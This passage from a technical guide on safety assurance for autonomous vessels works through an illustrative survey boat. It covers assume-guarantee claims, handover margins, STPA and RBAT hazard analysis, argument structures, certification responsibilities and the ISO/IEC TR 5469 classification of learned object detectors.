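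An owner can also make A so narrow that the claim is worthless, for example by assuming that every other vessel obeys the COLREGs. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) recommends instead that each road vehicle guarantee its own behaviour but assume that human drivers may break the law. The survey boat's owner also cannot assume that the radar detects every vessel. The planner's contract may contain that assumption, but a claim about the whole boat must count a missed vessel as the boat's failure.

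Glomsrud and colleagues want the **guarantee** (G) to be exact and quantitative enough to serve as a pass mark, such as "500 m between the nearest points of the two hulls" rather than "a safe distance". *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) proposes writing G in temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time, so that a computer can score simulated runs.

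**Probability.** The formula above counts only encounters in which A holds, because including the others can hide failures. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, counts a run as satisfying a contract if "A implies G" is true, which it always is when A is false. Suppose 900 of 1,000 simulated encounters fall outside the assumptions, and the boat fails in 10 of the other 100. It then satisfies the contract in 99% of all runs, yet fails in 10% of the encounters that the claim is about.

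"Per encounter" also needs a definition, because counting every vessel on the horizon would artificially lower the failure rate. For the survey boat, an encounter begins when another vessel comes within 2 nautical miles and ends when it is beyond that distance again. At 20 encounters a day for 150 days a year, a p of 1 in 1,000 allows an average of three failures a year. Three passes at 480 m might be tolerable, but three collisions would not be, so collisions need a separate claim with a far smaller p.

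The confidence level describes how strong the evidence is. At 95% confidence, the owner has used a test that a boat with a true failure rate above p would pass at most 5% of the time. The number of encounters the test needs is a statistical question for sea trials.

### Knowing when the assumptions hold

A guarantee that depends on assumption A is of little use at sea unless a person or system can detect that A is about to stop holding. Rødseth and Wennersberg address this with "constrained autonomy". It builds on their rule that nobody has to watch continuously as long as the time the automation can reliably look ahead (T_DL) is longer than the time the operator needs to take over (T_MR).

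If the survey boat's navigation system alerted the operator only at the edge of its operational design domain, the operator would have to take control instantly. Rødseth and Wennersberg therefore limit the automation to a smaller set of conditions, the constrained autonomy domain, from which there is still time to hand over. Suppose, for illustration, that the boat's software works down to a visibility of 2 nautical miles, the operator needs one minute to take over, and visibility in those waters falls by at most 0.2 miles a minute. The boat then has to alert the operator when visibility drops to 2.2 miles.

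This gives three modes of cooperation. Inside the constrained domain, the automation is in control and the operator can do something else. Between the two boundaries, such as at 2.1 miles, the automation can still steer but an operator has to pay continuous attention. Outside the design domain, the operator is in control and must be able to act at once. In the middle band, an operator who is only watching, or still reading the display after an alert, is not commanding course and speed, although Rødseth and Wennersberg regard the operator as in control there too. The survey boat's guarantee therefore has to hold down to 2 miles, even though the alert comes at 2.2.

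The scheme depends on the boat warning the operator in advance. The boat can measure how quickly fog, nightfall or the edge of a charted area is approaching, but a radar can fail instantly. No margin can give the operator a minute's notice of such a failure, so the boat must handle it alone until somebody takes over.

*Ships and marine technology* (2022), a vocabulary of autonomous ship systems from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls the radar failure a "tolerable event" if the design includes a response that keeps the boat within its operational envelope, perhaps by slowing down and relying on its cameras. Otherwise the boat has to enter a fallback state. A planned handover to the operator is neither a failure nor a fallback, because the envelope covers operation by people as well as by software.

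Like the IMO, ISO ties autonomy to the conditions under which a process has been "designed and verified" to run without human assistance. A process without that verification is only automatic. ISO advises against using "autonomy" without stating the process, period or conditions it applies to. By this definition, the survey boat's navigation becomes autonomous for one set of conditions at a time, as its owner verifies the claims for each set.

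### The survey boat's claims

The claims here concern the 12 m survey boat's passage to and from the survey area, at 10 knots along a coastal route beyond its operator's sight. The boat must keep at least 500 m away when passing other vessels. A suitable limit depends heavily on how a vessel is used. Dittmann and Blanke describe the GreenHopper, a real vessel of similar size (12.2 m), which is a harbour bus with a speed of 8 knots and room for 25 passengers. A 500 m limit would probably prevent it from operating in a harbour.

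The owner's assumptions, all illustrative, are as follows:

- The boat is on the coastal route, with a nautical mile of navigable water on either side.
- Visibility is at least 2 nautical miles and waves are no higher than 1.5 m.
- No more than four other vessels are within 2 nautical miles, and none is faster than 25 knots.
- Other vessels may break the COLREGs, but none deliberately chases the boat.
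- The radar, the positioning receiver and at least one camera pass their continuous self-checks.

Hake and colleagues cite an international standard under which a requirement should be, among other things, unambiguous, singular, feasible and verifiable. The versions in the table's left column fail most of these criteria. Assumptions A apply to every claim in the right column except the first sub-claim, which engineers test in a laboratory, and the last, which deals with equipment failures.

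| Claim | Badly stated | Well stated (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The boat navigates safely and predictably at all times. | When nobody is commanding the boat, it passes at least 500 m from every other vessel, failing in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, at 95% confidence. |
| 1. Same inputs, same outputs | The software is deterministic. | In ten replays of each of 200 recorded encounters, the released software gives identical course and speed orders every time. |
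| 2. Behaviour within bounds | The boat takes a sensible route around traffic. | In at least 999 of 1,000 encounters, every manoeuvre the planner chooses has a predicted closest point of approach of 600 m or more. |
| 3. Foreseeable to the operator | The operator has full awareness of the situation. | When worsening visibility or traffic is about to break an assumption, the boat alerts the operator at least 60 seconds before, in 99% of cases. |
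| 4. Readable by other mariners | The boat's intentions are clear. | One minute after the boat begins to turn, watchkeepers in a simulator correctly name the side on which it will pass in 95% of encounters. |
| 5. Fails in known ways | The boat is fail-safe. | After any single failure on the owner's list, the boat begins the listed response within 10 seconds. |

Each sub-claim removes a reason to doubt the top claim. Replays show that an earlier result still applies to the released software. The planner aims for 600 m so that errors in tracking and steering can reduce the distance by 100 m without breaking the limit. This is in line with the principle of Glomsrud and colleagues that the part that decides must allow for the inaccuracy of the parts around it. The alert keeps people from relying on the guarantee once its assumptions no longer hold. A ferry officer who misreads the boat may turn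 towards it and close the distance. A boat whose radar fails during an encounter still has to get out of the way.

Some loopholes remain. A boat that sounded an alert every five minutes would satisfy the third sub-claim, so the owner should add a limit on needless alerts. The list of failures could also be too short. None of the claims establishes that 500 m is safe, so the owner needs a separate safety claim. It could be that a boat which keeps this distance has no more collisions than a crewed survey boat in the same waters and that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

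The owner should also check that the guarantee is physically possible. Suppose a vessel heads straight for the boat at speed v and holds its course, while the boat turns onto the best escape course at speed u. If u is less than v and the vessels are a distance D apart when the boat has turned, the greatest distance at which they can pass is D × u/v. For a 10-knot boat and a 25-knot vessel this is 0.4 D, so the boat must be on its escape course while the vessel is still at least 1,250 m away to guarantee 500 m. If the boat needs 30 seconds to detect the other vessel, decide and turn, the two close another 540 m in a head-on approach. The sensors must therefore detect the vessel at about 1,790 m, just under a nautical mile. For a 40-knot vessel the figure is about 2,770 m, so a boat whose sensors reach only a nautical mile can meet the guarantee at the assumed 25 knots but not at 40.

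The distance can also conflict with the COLREGs. When the boat is the stand-on vessel, it has to keep its course and speed even if the officer of a ferry giving way plans to pass 400 m behind it. The COLREGs allow a stand-on vessel to act once it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not taking appropriate action, so the owner might define "apparent" as a predicted pass of under 500 m when the ferry is a nautical mile away. The ferry's officer could fairly object that 400 m was appropriate. Some of these cases will have to go to the assessor, who may prefer a smaller limit when the boat is the stand-on vessel.

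### Does this remove the benefit of autonomy?

People build autonomous vessels partly because nobody can list every situation in advance. A critic might say that such a vessel is just an expensive autopilot if its owner has to set its behaviour before it sails.

The usual reply is to set limits on outcomes and let the software choose the path. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that, because AI systems in general are used partly for their original, unpredictable output, it often makes more sense to predict whether the result will be safe than to predict every step. Vessels can already work this way. In what ISO calls "tactical control", an operator changes the minimum closest point of approach and the ship works out the avoiding manoeuvre. The survey boat may slow down, turn early or pass behind a ferry, as long as it stays at least 500 m away.

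This answers most of the objection. Fixing the path can still be better on a short, simple route, as with the ferry that changes only its speed. And if the boat's turns have to be large enough for other mariners to notice, the planner can't use some courses, including a few that would have been efficient and safe.

Limits on outcomes have a drawback too. If a line of anchored ships leaves a gap 800 m wide, a boat that must stay at least 500 m from them has to go round or wait, even if a competent skipper would go straight through. The owner could add a second claim with a 200 m limit for passing anchored vessels at 4 knots. That claim would need its own assumptions and tests, so every freedom the owner wants the boat to have adds to the evidence required.

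## Building the argument from hazards to evidence

The survey boat's top claim is that, when nobody is commanding it, it passes at least 500 m from every other vessel, failing in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. To support this, the owner has to work out what could bring the boat closer and then find evidence that each cause is rare enough. An argument built backwards from the tests the builder has already run tends to leave out failures that nobody thought of testing.

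### How the boat could leave its limits

A traditional hazard analysis examines what happens when each component breaks. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), one of the methods the MASS Code suggests, examines failures of control instead. It treats an accident as the result of a dangerous command or the absence of a necessary one. This suits an autonomous vessel, which can hit a kayak even when every component works as designed. In *Safety Verification for Autonomous Ships*, Rokseth, Haugen and Utne apply STPA to a ship concept in which software steers and an operator ashore supervises or takes over.

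The analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The losses Rokseth and colleagues list are collision with a moving obstacle, collision with a fixed one, and loss of navigational control. Their hazards are coming closer to an obstacle than a set distance, breaking the COLREGs or failing to behave sensibly at sea, and losing some or all ability to manoeuvre. For the survey boat, the distance hazard is that another vessel is less than 500 m away, which is the negation of the top claim.

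They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. On the survey boat, the planner sends a course and speed to the control system, which moves the rudder and throttle. The radar, cameras and positioning receiver feed the tracking software, which sends its results to the planner and the operator's display. The operator can send a new route or take over with a joystick, which bypasses the planner. The drawing should also include the power supply, because a rudder order has no effect without power.

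In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each order could be unsafe. The table lists these for the planner's order "alter course to starboard". The boat's figures are illustrative throughout.

| How the order goes wrong | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | A vessel approaches head-on and the planner does not order the turn. |
| Given when it is unsafe | The planner orders the turn while a ferry is overtaking close on the starboard side. |
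| Too early, too late or out of order | The planner orders the turn so late that a 25-knot vessel is within 1,250 m before the boat reaches its new course. |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The boat turns back across the other vessel's bow, or keeps going until it runs out of deep water. |

The 1,250 m figure is the limit worked out earlier for a guaranteed 500 m pass. Each row includes a situation because a turn that is required when a vessel is ahead is dangerous when a ferry is alongside.

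A safety measure can itself be an unsafe control action. In one of Rokseth and colleagues' examples, the ship prompts its operator to take manual control in the middle of a collision-avoidance manoeuvre, and the operator cannot find a safe route in time.

The last step is to trace each unsafe action back through the control structure to find causal scenarios. The survey boat might turn too late for any of these reasons:

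- A wooden yacht reflects so little radar energy that the boat has no firm track until the yacht is 1,000 m away.
- The tracking software misjudges a ship's course by 5 degrees, so the planner expects a comfortable pass.
- The operator has just handed back control, but the control system is still in remote-control mode and rejects the planner's order.
- A worn pump moves the rudder slowly.

Only the worn pump involves a component failure. In an earlier study of vessels that hold position with thrusters, Rokseth and two colleagues also found that many relevant accident scenarios did not necessarily involve component failures.

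The owner can derive a safety requirement from each scenario, such as "the control system accepts the planner's orders within 2 seconds after the operator hands back control". But STPA doesn't estimate how often a scenario will happen, and it cannot prove that the list of scenarios is complete. If the analysts leave the power supply out of their drawing, they will probably miss its failures too.

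### From a scenario to a test

Rokseth and colleagues then derive tests from the scenarios. They begin with one in which an operator sends the ship along a route that is safe only if nothing breaks, wrongly believing that the ship could still avoid obstacles after its worst single failure. To prevent this, they call for software that repeatedly simulates such failures and warns the operator if one would bring the ship too close to an obstacle. Vessels that hold position with thrusters commonly carry similar software.

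The new software can fail too, so STPA is applied to it. The analysis identifies 28 scenarios in which the software might wrongly approve a route, and two of them are developed into tests.

In one, the software underestimates how much power or steering the ship would lose. The researchers first pick the key variables, the quantities that reveal whether the scenario has happened. Here these are the estimated loss and the actual loss. The acceptance criterion follows directly: the estimate must never be smaller than the actual loss. They then choose three ways to check it:

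1. **Documentation review.** An expert looks for factors the software ignores and notes any doubtful assumptions, which become cases for the other two checks.
2. **Simulator test.** A detailed simulator stands in for the ship. The testers trigger each candidate failure in many configurations and compare the simulated loss with the software's estimate.
3. **Sea trial.** The ship sails in a straight line at a fixed speed while the testers trigger a failure. They log the greatest output of each remaining rudder, propeller or thruster, then repeat the failure in the simulator.

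Most of the testing takes place in the simulator because some failures are too dangerous to trigger at sea and there are too many combinations to test there. The main purpose of the sea trial is to show whether the simulator can be trusted.

The other scenario needs different evidence. The operator sends a new route while the ship is in a mode that does not accept one. The real autopilot rejects the route, but the copy of the autopilot inside the prediction software accepts it, so the software checks a route that the ship is not following. Simulating more failures would not reveal this mismatch, so an expert has to compare the logic of the two autopilots. The crew can then confirm the result by sending one new route at sea.

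This work demonstrates a method on a concept, and some of its pass criteria are too loosely defined for a safety case. The difference between trial and simulator should be "reasonably small". The estimate has to be high enough in "any" circumstance, which no finite set of tests can establish. An owner would have to supply numbers and a list of circumstances. The advice to start early is sound, because a sea trial of this kind needs a way to trigger failures artificially, and that is much easier to design into a ship than to add later.

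For the survey boat and the wooden yacht, the key measurements are how far apart they are when the survey boat first has a firm track of the yacht, when it reaches its new course, and when the two are closest. The survey boat passes the test if it is on its new course while the yacht is still at least 1,250 m away. In the simulator, the testers would vary the strength of the yacht's radar echo, its speed and the height of the waves. At sea, they would repeat a few cases with a real wooden boat on a slightly offset course, so that nobody would be hurt if the survey boat failed to turn.

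Suppose the boat detects a 25-knot vessel at 1,500 m and needs 30 seconds to confirm the track, decide and turn. The two close by 540 m in that time, leaving 960 m, so the widest possible pass is 0.4 × 960 m, or 384 m. The boat fails the test even though the planner and the steering worked perfectly.

### Ranking scenarios without probabilities

An analysis like this can produce hundreds of scenarios, and the owner has to decide which deserve the most attention, usually by combining each scenario's probability with its severity. Bureau Veritas, another classification society, adds a frequency score (1 to 7) to a severity score (1 to 5), according to Rajabally and Wylie.

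The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) takes a different approach in its Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). EMSA hired DNV GL, now DNV, to develop the tool because flag states were assessing autonomous ships case by case and could end up with different levels of safety. *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (EMSA, 2021) explains why the developers abandoned probability. A pump wears out at a rate engineers can measure on other pumps, but software fails because somebody overlooked a requirement or a dependency, and the mistake can stay hidden until particular circumstances arise.

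Carmakers, railways and airlines have the same problem. They set an integrity level for each function and require more rigorous development at higher levels. EMSA's report says it is hard to show that software developed this way fails as rarely as its level implies, but that the schemes seem to work quite well.

RBAT originally rated each scenario by the severity of its worst outcome and the effectiveness of the measures that would prevent it. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) adds a third factor, exposure, which is the share of operating time in which the danger, such as small craft nearby, is present. Exposure is low below 1%, medium from 1% to 10%, and high above 10%.

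The analysts take a control action, such as adjusting the ship's speed, and apply eight guidewords to it, including "not provided" and "stops too soon". For each unsafe condition, they rate the worst credible outcome if nothing prevents it, on a scale from a single minor injury to several deaths. They then grade the mitigation.

| Effectiveness | What has to be in place |
|---|---|
| Low | Little or no ability to detect a fault and recover from it |
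| Moderate | Built-in recovery from single hardware failures and some design errors |
| Medium | Built-in recovery and one independent measure that works whatever the cause |
| High | Built-in recovery and two such measures |
| Very high | Built-in recovery and three such measures |
| Extremely high | Built-in recovery and four such measures |

Without built-in recovery, the independent measures earn one grade less. A risk matrix for each level of exposure then turns the grades into a high, medium or low risk. The owner must reduce a high risk whatever the cost and a medium one as far as is reasonably practicable, and can leave a low one alone. (The label "ALARP" has since moved from the lowest band to the middle one.)

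Most of the difficulty is in deciding which measures are independent. A measure cannot rely on the system that has failed, and two measures that rely on the same means of detection count as one. Suppose the survey boat's software fails to recognise a kayak, and the owner lists three safeguards: a separate radar alarm that stops the boat, an operator who watches the camera images and can order a stop, and an operator who can take over with a joystick. The radar may not show a kayak, so the alarm does not count. The stop order and the joystick both depend on the operator noticing the kayak on the same screen, so they count as one safeguard. Its effectiveness is medium, or only moderate if the data link drops. If spray on the lens caused the failure, the operator cannot see the kayak either, so the analysts must treat that cause as a separate scenario.

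Kvinnesland and colleagues expect supervision to be one grade less effective in many scenarios when the operator is on call (passive supervision) instead of watching (active supervision). They also compare collisions with a ship and a kayak in a harbour. A speed limit may make a collision with the ship survivable but do little to protect a kayaker, so the risk to the kayaker can be higher even though the worst collision with a ship would kill more people.

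RBAT lets an owner rank software hazards without inventing probabilities, and it identifies safeguards that would fail together. Rajabally and Wylie expect it to help equipment makers and shipowners understand one another's safety work. RBAT cannot show that the survey boat's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because "high" effectiveness is a count of safeguards and might correspond to 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000. Counting also tends to treat a weak safeguard like a strong one, although an owner may argue for extra credit for, say, an emergency stop that meets a demanding machinery standard. If the crew use a safeguard often enough to have a record of its failures, the owner may calculate probabilities instead.

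Analysts also rely on judgement to decide whether each safeguard qualifies, and they examine each function on the assumption that related functions are working, so they can overlook combinations of small errors. Testing was limited too. According to EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022), DNV's own specialists tried the tool on three invented vessels, a cargo ship and two ferries. They concluded that it identified the main challenges but needed changes to separate levels of risk more accurately. The developers had left out uncrewed surface vessels because these are small and simple compared with conventional ships. The survey boat's owner can reasonably use RBAT to decide where to look for evidence, but a good grade is not itself evidence for the top claim.

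### Three ways to divide the claim

The scenarios now need to become part of an argument. A claim about every encounter is too broad to support in one step, so the owner can divide it by operating mode, function or hazard.

Dividing the argument by operating mode gives separate claims for supervised and unsupervised running, and another for remote control if the case covers it. This makes clear who is responsible at each moment, but it hides what happens between modes. If the control system rejects the planner's order just after a handover from remote control, the vessel is no longer remotely controlled and not yet properly autonomous, so the failure could fall outside every branch of the argument. The same radar trials may also appear under each mode, which makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is.

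Suppliers usually prefer to divide by function because they test sensors, planners and steering separately, but individually acceptable errors can add up. If the owner allows the tracking software an error of 60 m and the steering another 60 m, both can pass their tests and their combined error can still exceed the 100 m margin between the planner's target of 600 m and the claimed 500 m. The size of the functions matters too. Kvinnesland and colleagues warn that a broadly drawn function takes on the risk of its most critical part, and the reader cannot see which part that is.

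The owner can divide the argument by hazard, with separate branches for collision, grounding and loss of control. This structure follows naturally from STPA and is probably closest to how a regulator thinks. But a turn that avoids a ferry may put the boat on a sandbank, and neither the collision branch nor the grounding branch shows that conflict. A single false position from the satellite receiver can also invalidate the arguments in both branches. If nobody thought of a hazard, the diagram doesn't show that it is missing.

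Since each division hides something different, it makes sense to use more than one. The University of York's guidance on Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), from 2022, does this. It consists of reusable argument patterns in Goal Structuring Notation, for any autonomous system rather than ships alone. Rajabally and Wylie summarise it in eight steps:

1. Define the operating domain and what the system will do there.
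2. Consider every interaction between the system and its surroundings to find the hazardous scenarios.
3. Set safety requirements that deal with those scenarios, or shrink the domain to exclude them.
4. Divide the requirements among the parts of the design, level by level.
5. Show that the design at each level meets its requirements and that the designers made suitable decisions.
6. Look for hazardous failures at each level and deal with them.
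7. Show that the system notices when it leaves its domain and stays safe outside it and on the way out.
8. Verify that the system meets its safety requirements.

The argument begins with hazards and moves to components, covering both normal performance and failure at every level. Step 7 deals with some of the transitions that a division by mode leaves out.

SACE's top claim is that the system sufficiently mitigates all hazards, both inside and outside its defined operating context. The survey boat's claim is narrower because it applies only while its assumptions hold. If those assumptions exclude fog, the claim remains true even if the boat hits a yacht in fog. An owner who follows SACE therefore needs a second branch of the argument, covering what the boat does when an assumption fails.

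The patterns help an author avoid leaving out a whole topic, but they cannot guarantee that the content is right. "All hazards" covers only the hazards found by the search in step 2, and somebody still has to decide what "sufficiently" means.

### One branch in full

The survey boat's owner can divide the argument first by whether the assumptions hold, then by hazard, then by type of encounter, and finally by function. Dividing by encounter simplifies the arithmetic, because if head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters each have a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, so does any mixture of them. The branch here covers head-on encounters in which the other vessel continues to approach at up to 25 knots.

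The claim is that, when nobody is commanding the boat, it passes closer than 500 m to the other vessel in at most 1 in 1,000 head-on encounters, with 95% confidence.

The argument applies to the boat on passage at 10 knots, running a named software release. An encounter is head-on if the other vessel is within 15 degrees of the bow and the two courses differ by 160 to 200 degrees. These limits are deliberately wide to include doubtful cases.

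**Assumptions.** All the assumptions already listed for the passage apply, including the limits on visibility, waves and the number of vessels nearby.

The boat can pass too close to the other vessel only if it tracks that vessel late, chooses the wrong manoeuvre, turns late, abandons the turn, or misses its planned distance by too much, or if the other vessel turns into its path. The chance that at least one of these happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, even if they tend to happen together. The allowances for these events must therefore add up to no more than 10 in 10,000.

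The distances in the sub-claims are worked out backwards. The planner aims for 600 m, so the boat has to be on its new course while the other vessel is still 1,500 m away (0.4 × 1,500 = 600). The two close at about 18 m a second. The turn takes 15 seconds, so the order to turn has to come by 1,770 m. Deciding takes another 5 seconds, so the boat needs a firm track by 1,860 m. Confirming a track takes 10 seconds, so the sensors have to detect the vessel by 2,040 m. The earlier calculation aimed for only 500 m and gave a detection distance of 1,790 m. A radar chosen on that basis would detect the vessel too late to keep the planner's margin.

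| Sub-claim | Failures allowed per 10,000 encounters | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The boat has a firm track before the vessel is within 1,860 m. | 4 | Sensor trials with small, large, wooden and metal craft in the worst permitted weather; separate evidence for the camera's learned detector |
| 2. Before the vessel is within 1,770 m, the planner orders a turn to starboard with a predicted pass of at least 600 m. | 2 | Simulated encounters; review of the planner's rules; replays to show that the results apply to the released software |
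| 3. The boat is on its new course before the vessel is within 1,500 m. | 1 | Turning trials at the worst permitted load and sea state; failure records for the steering gear; tests of orders given just after a handover |
| 4. The boat does not turn back until the vessel is past and clear. | 1 | Simulated encounters in which tracks fade or a third vessel appears; a smaller set of sea trials |
| 5. Tracking and steering errors reduce the planned distance by no more than 100 m. | 1 | Comparison of predicted and measured passing distances at sea |
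| 6. The other vessel does not turn into the boat's new path too late for the boat to respond. | 1 | Recorded traffic on the route; trials with watchkeepers in a ship simulator |

The earlier list of claims allowed the planner to fail in 1 of 1,000 encounters. That would use up the whole allowance and leave no room for any other failure, so the planner now has to meet a stricter limit. The confidence level for each sub-claim does not need to be stricter. If the owner tests each sub-claim at 95% confidence, the whole branch also has 95% confidence, because the total can exceed its limit only if at least one sub-claim is false, and that sub-claim had at most a 5% chance of passing its test.

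Some rows will be much harder to support than others. No one will run tens of thousands of turning trials to establish sub-claim 3 directly, so the owner has to combine a modest number of trials with reliability data and explain why the combination is enough. For sub-claim 1, the detector needs a separate argument, and guidance for it is available in AMLAS, York's companion guidance, and in the report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

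Sub-claim 6 looks weakest, so it would be a good place for an assessor to start looking for defeaters. It concerns other people's behaviour, and records from ordinary ships may not show how a skipper reacts to a small boat with nobody on board. If the owner can support only 5 failures in 10,000 for this sub-claim, the allowance for the other sub-claims would have to shrink to a total of 5 in 10,000, or the top claim would have to allow more failures.

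### "Safe to operate" and "operate safely"

The boat's builder can supply most of the evidence for tracking, planning and steering, but only the operator can choose a quiet route or season. The Royal Navy has a formal version of this division. Baker and Balfour explain in *Certifying for Operate Safely* that the Platform Authority, the Ministry of Defence's technical authority for a ship, argues that the ship is "safe to operate". The navy, as the operator, argues that its people will "operate safely". On a crewed ship, the first argument covers matters such as structure, stability and machinery, while the second covers procedures, crew numbers and training.

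Keeping a lookout and avoiding collisions used to be the operator's responsibility, not the platform's, because people did both. Software that takes over the watch does the operator's task but is supplied as part of the platform. The navy can assess a crew's competence by sending them to its sea-training organisation, and Baker and Balfour ask how anyone could assess a machine's.

In October 2023, naval certifiers approved an autonomous version of the Pacific 24, a small naval boat, to run by remote control with nobody on board, within limited areas and for experiments only. While the boat had a crew, the operator's safety arrangements covered the risk of hitting somebody else's boat. Once the crew had gone, the certifiers expected the Platform Authority to manage that risk.

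Baker and Balfour object that engineering can only partly reduce this risk. The Platform Authority can provide an emergency stop that shuts off the automation when the link fails or the operator orders it. The operator is responsible for keeping other people out of the area, managing the link and knowing when to use the stop. Baker and Balfour point out that drone regulation treats the danger to uninvolved people as an operating matter.

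Baker and Balfour also complain that the certifiers who watched the trials had no specific criteria for judging them, and suggest that a lack of trust leads certifiers to ask more of autonomous boats than of crewed ones. Baker works for the ministry's procurement organisation and Balfour for the naval unit that ran the boat, so they give the applicant's view. Their complaint about missing criteria is still fair, because nobody can prepare evidence to meet criteria that do not exist.

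Their objection is convincing for a boat that stops whenever it loses its link, since its automation never has to run without one. It is less convincing for the survey boat, which keeps choosing its own manoeuvres when nobody is commanding it. The operator cannot inspect the planner or correct it in time, and training operators ashore will not make the boat turn earlier, so only the people who built the planner can show that it meets sub-claim 2.

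A better rule might be to assign each sub-claim to whoever can change the thing it describes. The builder would then answer for sub-claims 1 to 5, and the operator for most of sub-claim 6 and for keeping the boat within the traffic and weather conditions the case assumes. Handover needs evidence from both, because the builder decides how quickly the control system changes mode and the operator decides when to release the joystick. Rajabally and Wylie report that industry workshops on assuring autonomy similarly concluded that suppliers and users would have to collaborate closely. The survey boat's owner should name one person to check that the builder's list of assumptions matches the operator's procedures. If the builder assumes no more than four vessels nearby and the operator's procedures don't include counting them, both halves of the case can look complete even though the boat could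 enter heavier traffic than the builder assumed.

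## Evidence for learned components such as object detection

In the head-on branch, the largest share of the failure allowance, 4 encounters in 10,000, goes to the sub-claim that the boat has a firm track of the other vessel early enough. Part of that track comes from the cameras' object detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures. The detector has no hand-written rules to review, so the owner needs other kinds of evidence.

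### A repeatable planner on an unrepeatable vessel

Suppose a survey boat's planner follows fixed rules, so the same list of nearby vessels always produces the same command. The list depends on the detector, which gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the tracking software discards anything below 0.5. All figures for this boat are illustrative. On one run, a kayak scores 0.52 and the planner turns the boat to starboard. On the next, slightly more glare lowers the score to 0.48, so the planner receives an empty list and the boat holds its course. An error of a few pixels can also move a ship's detected position from 14.9 to 15.1 degrees off the bow, which is enough for the planner to stop treating the encounter as head-on.

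The detector may also be repeatable, because a trained network usually performs fixed arithmetic. A replayed recording then produces the same detections every time, and the boat passes the replay test. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that such models are often deterministic, but their output seems probabilistic because the surroundings are too varied for anyone to check the response to every state. Tiny changes to an image can also produce very different output. Attackers usually have to calculate such changes deliberately, but sensor noise or a hardware failure might have a similar effect.

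Engineers can measure how much small changes in the detector's reports affect the planner's orders. They could alter the reports in recorded encounters, for example by dropping three frames or shifting a bearing by half a degree, and count how often the order changes. Turning 32 degrees instead of 30 is harmless, but turning to port instead of starboard can be dangerous. The planner could require several seconds of consistent reports before reversing an order, but the vessels would keep closing during that time.

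### Usage levels and technology classes

Rajabally and Wylie point out that the electronics safety standard IEC 61508 does not cover machine learning. TR 5469 supplements it with a scheme that grades a technology by how it is used and how far existing methods can assure it. The table gives the usage levels with examples for the survey boat.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Survey boat example |
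|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | The detector, when the planner acts on its reports |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A program that warns the operator of spray on a lens |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that tunes the planner's rules before release |
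| B2 | Used only during development, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test scenarios to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A route optimiser that may send the boat through busier water |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Software that labels seabed features on a separate computer |

Engineers can fully specify Class I technology, and can develop and review it under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but extra requirements and tests can make up for what they lack. ISO and IEC knew of no adequate set of methods for assuring Class III technology when they published the report in 2024. Barker and colleagues offer their own examples: a rule-based expert system for Class I, a learned perception module for Class II, and a controller that keeps learning in open surroundings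 for Class III.

Parts of one component can fall into different classes. For example, the software libraries a neural network runs on can be Class I while the trained network is Class II or III. At level D, existing methods are enough for every class. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows a system to keep learning in service, so the survey boat's detector must not learn at sea, and a version retrained ashore needs its own evidence.

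TR 5469 is guidance, so an owner cannot be certified against it. ISO/IEC is preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, with the same title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It has a part for requirements. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on the draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

### A collision avoidance system as an example

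Barker and colleagues apply the scheme to a hypothetical collision avoidance system in which a deep neural network identifies objects in camera images. They rate it Class II because it does not learn at sea and has other inputs, such as radar, for redundancy. On a fully autonomous vessel, its usage level is A1.

The assessment then follows three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage, the engineers choose the properties the system should have, the methods for achieving and checking them, and the criteria for accepting the result. Barker and colleagues work through one property, specifiability, at the learning stage. The network must identify diverse objects correctly and cope with unpredictable behaviour in varying weather and sea states. Its developers therefore specify how much data they need and which object classes, weather, sea areas and backgrounds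 the data must include. They also write a labelling policy, set a minimum number of annotators, and have independent reviewers check a random sample of labels.

TR 5469 gives a comparable example for the output stage, a factory robot that stops when its cameras show somebody too close. The property there is verifiability, so the developers have to define a correct output and the range of inputs to test, then measure performance for single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the complete data set. They also decide in advance how much testing will be enough. For the acquisition stage, the survey boat's owner might choose robustness as the property and require at least one camera to have a clear view ahead 99% of the time in the worst permitted spray.

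Barker and colleagues give no numerical thresholds or test results, so an owner can learn from their example which questions to answer but not what counts as a good answer. They recommend a "crawl, walk, run" approach, in which a vessel starts at level A2, with a person authorising decisions, and moves to A1 as evidence accumulates. This helps only if the operator confirms each manoeuvre, because if the operator just watches while the planner acts, the detector is already at A1.

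They also suggest "reducing" a Class III technology's class by restricting where it operates, adding redundancy or providing a fallback. Restricting online learning could plausibly reduce the class. Adding a radar makes the boat less dependent on the network but does not make the network easier to analyse. TR 5469 classifies a design change that separates the risks from the learned component as a move to usage level C, which seems the better description.

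### How far away the boat must detect a vessel

The criterion that matters most for collision avoidance is a distance:

required detection range = closing speed × (tracking time + decision time + manoeuvre time) + passing distance

When the survey boat, travelling at 10 knots, meets a 20-knot vessel head-on, they close at 30 knots, or 15.4 m/s. If the boat needs 20 seconds to confirm a track, 5 to decide and 60 to turn and move aside, the required detection range is 15.4 × 85 + 500 m, or about 1.8 km. Each extra second of tracking adds about 15 m to that range.

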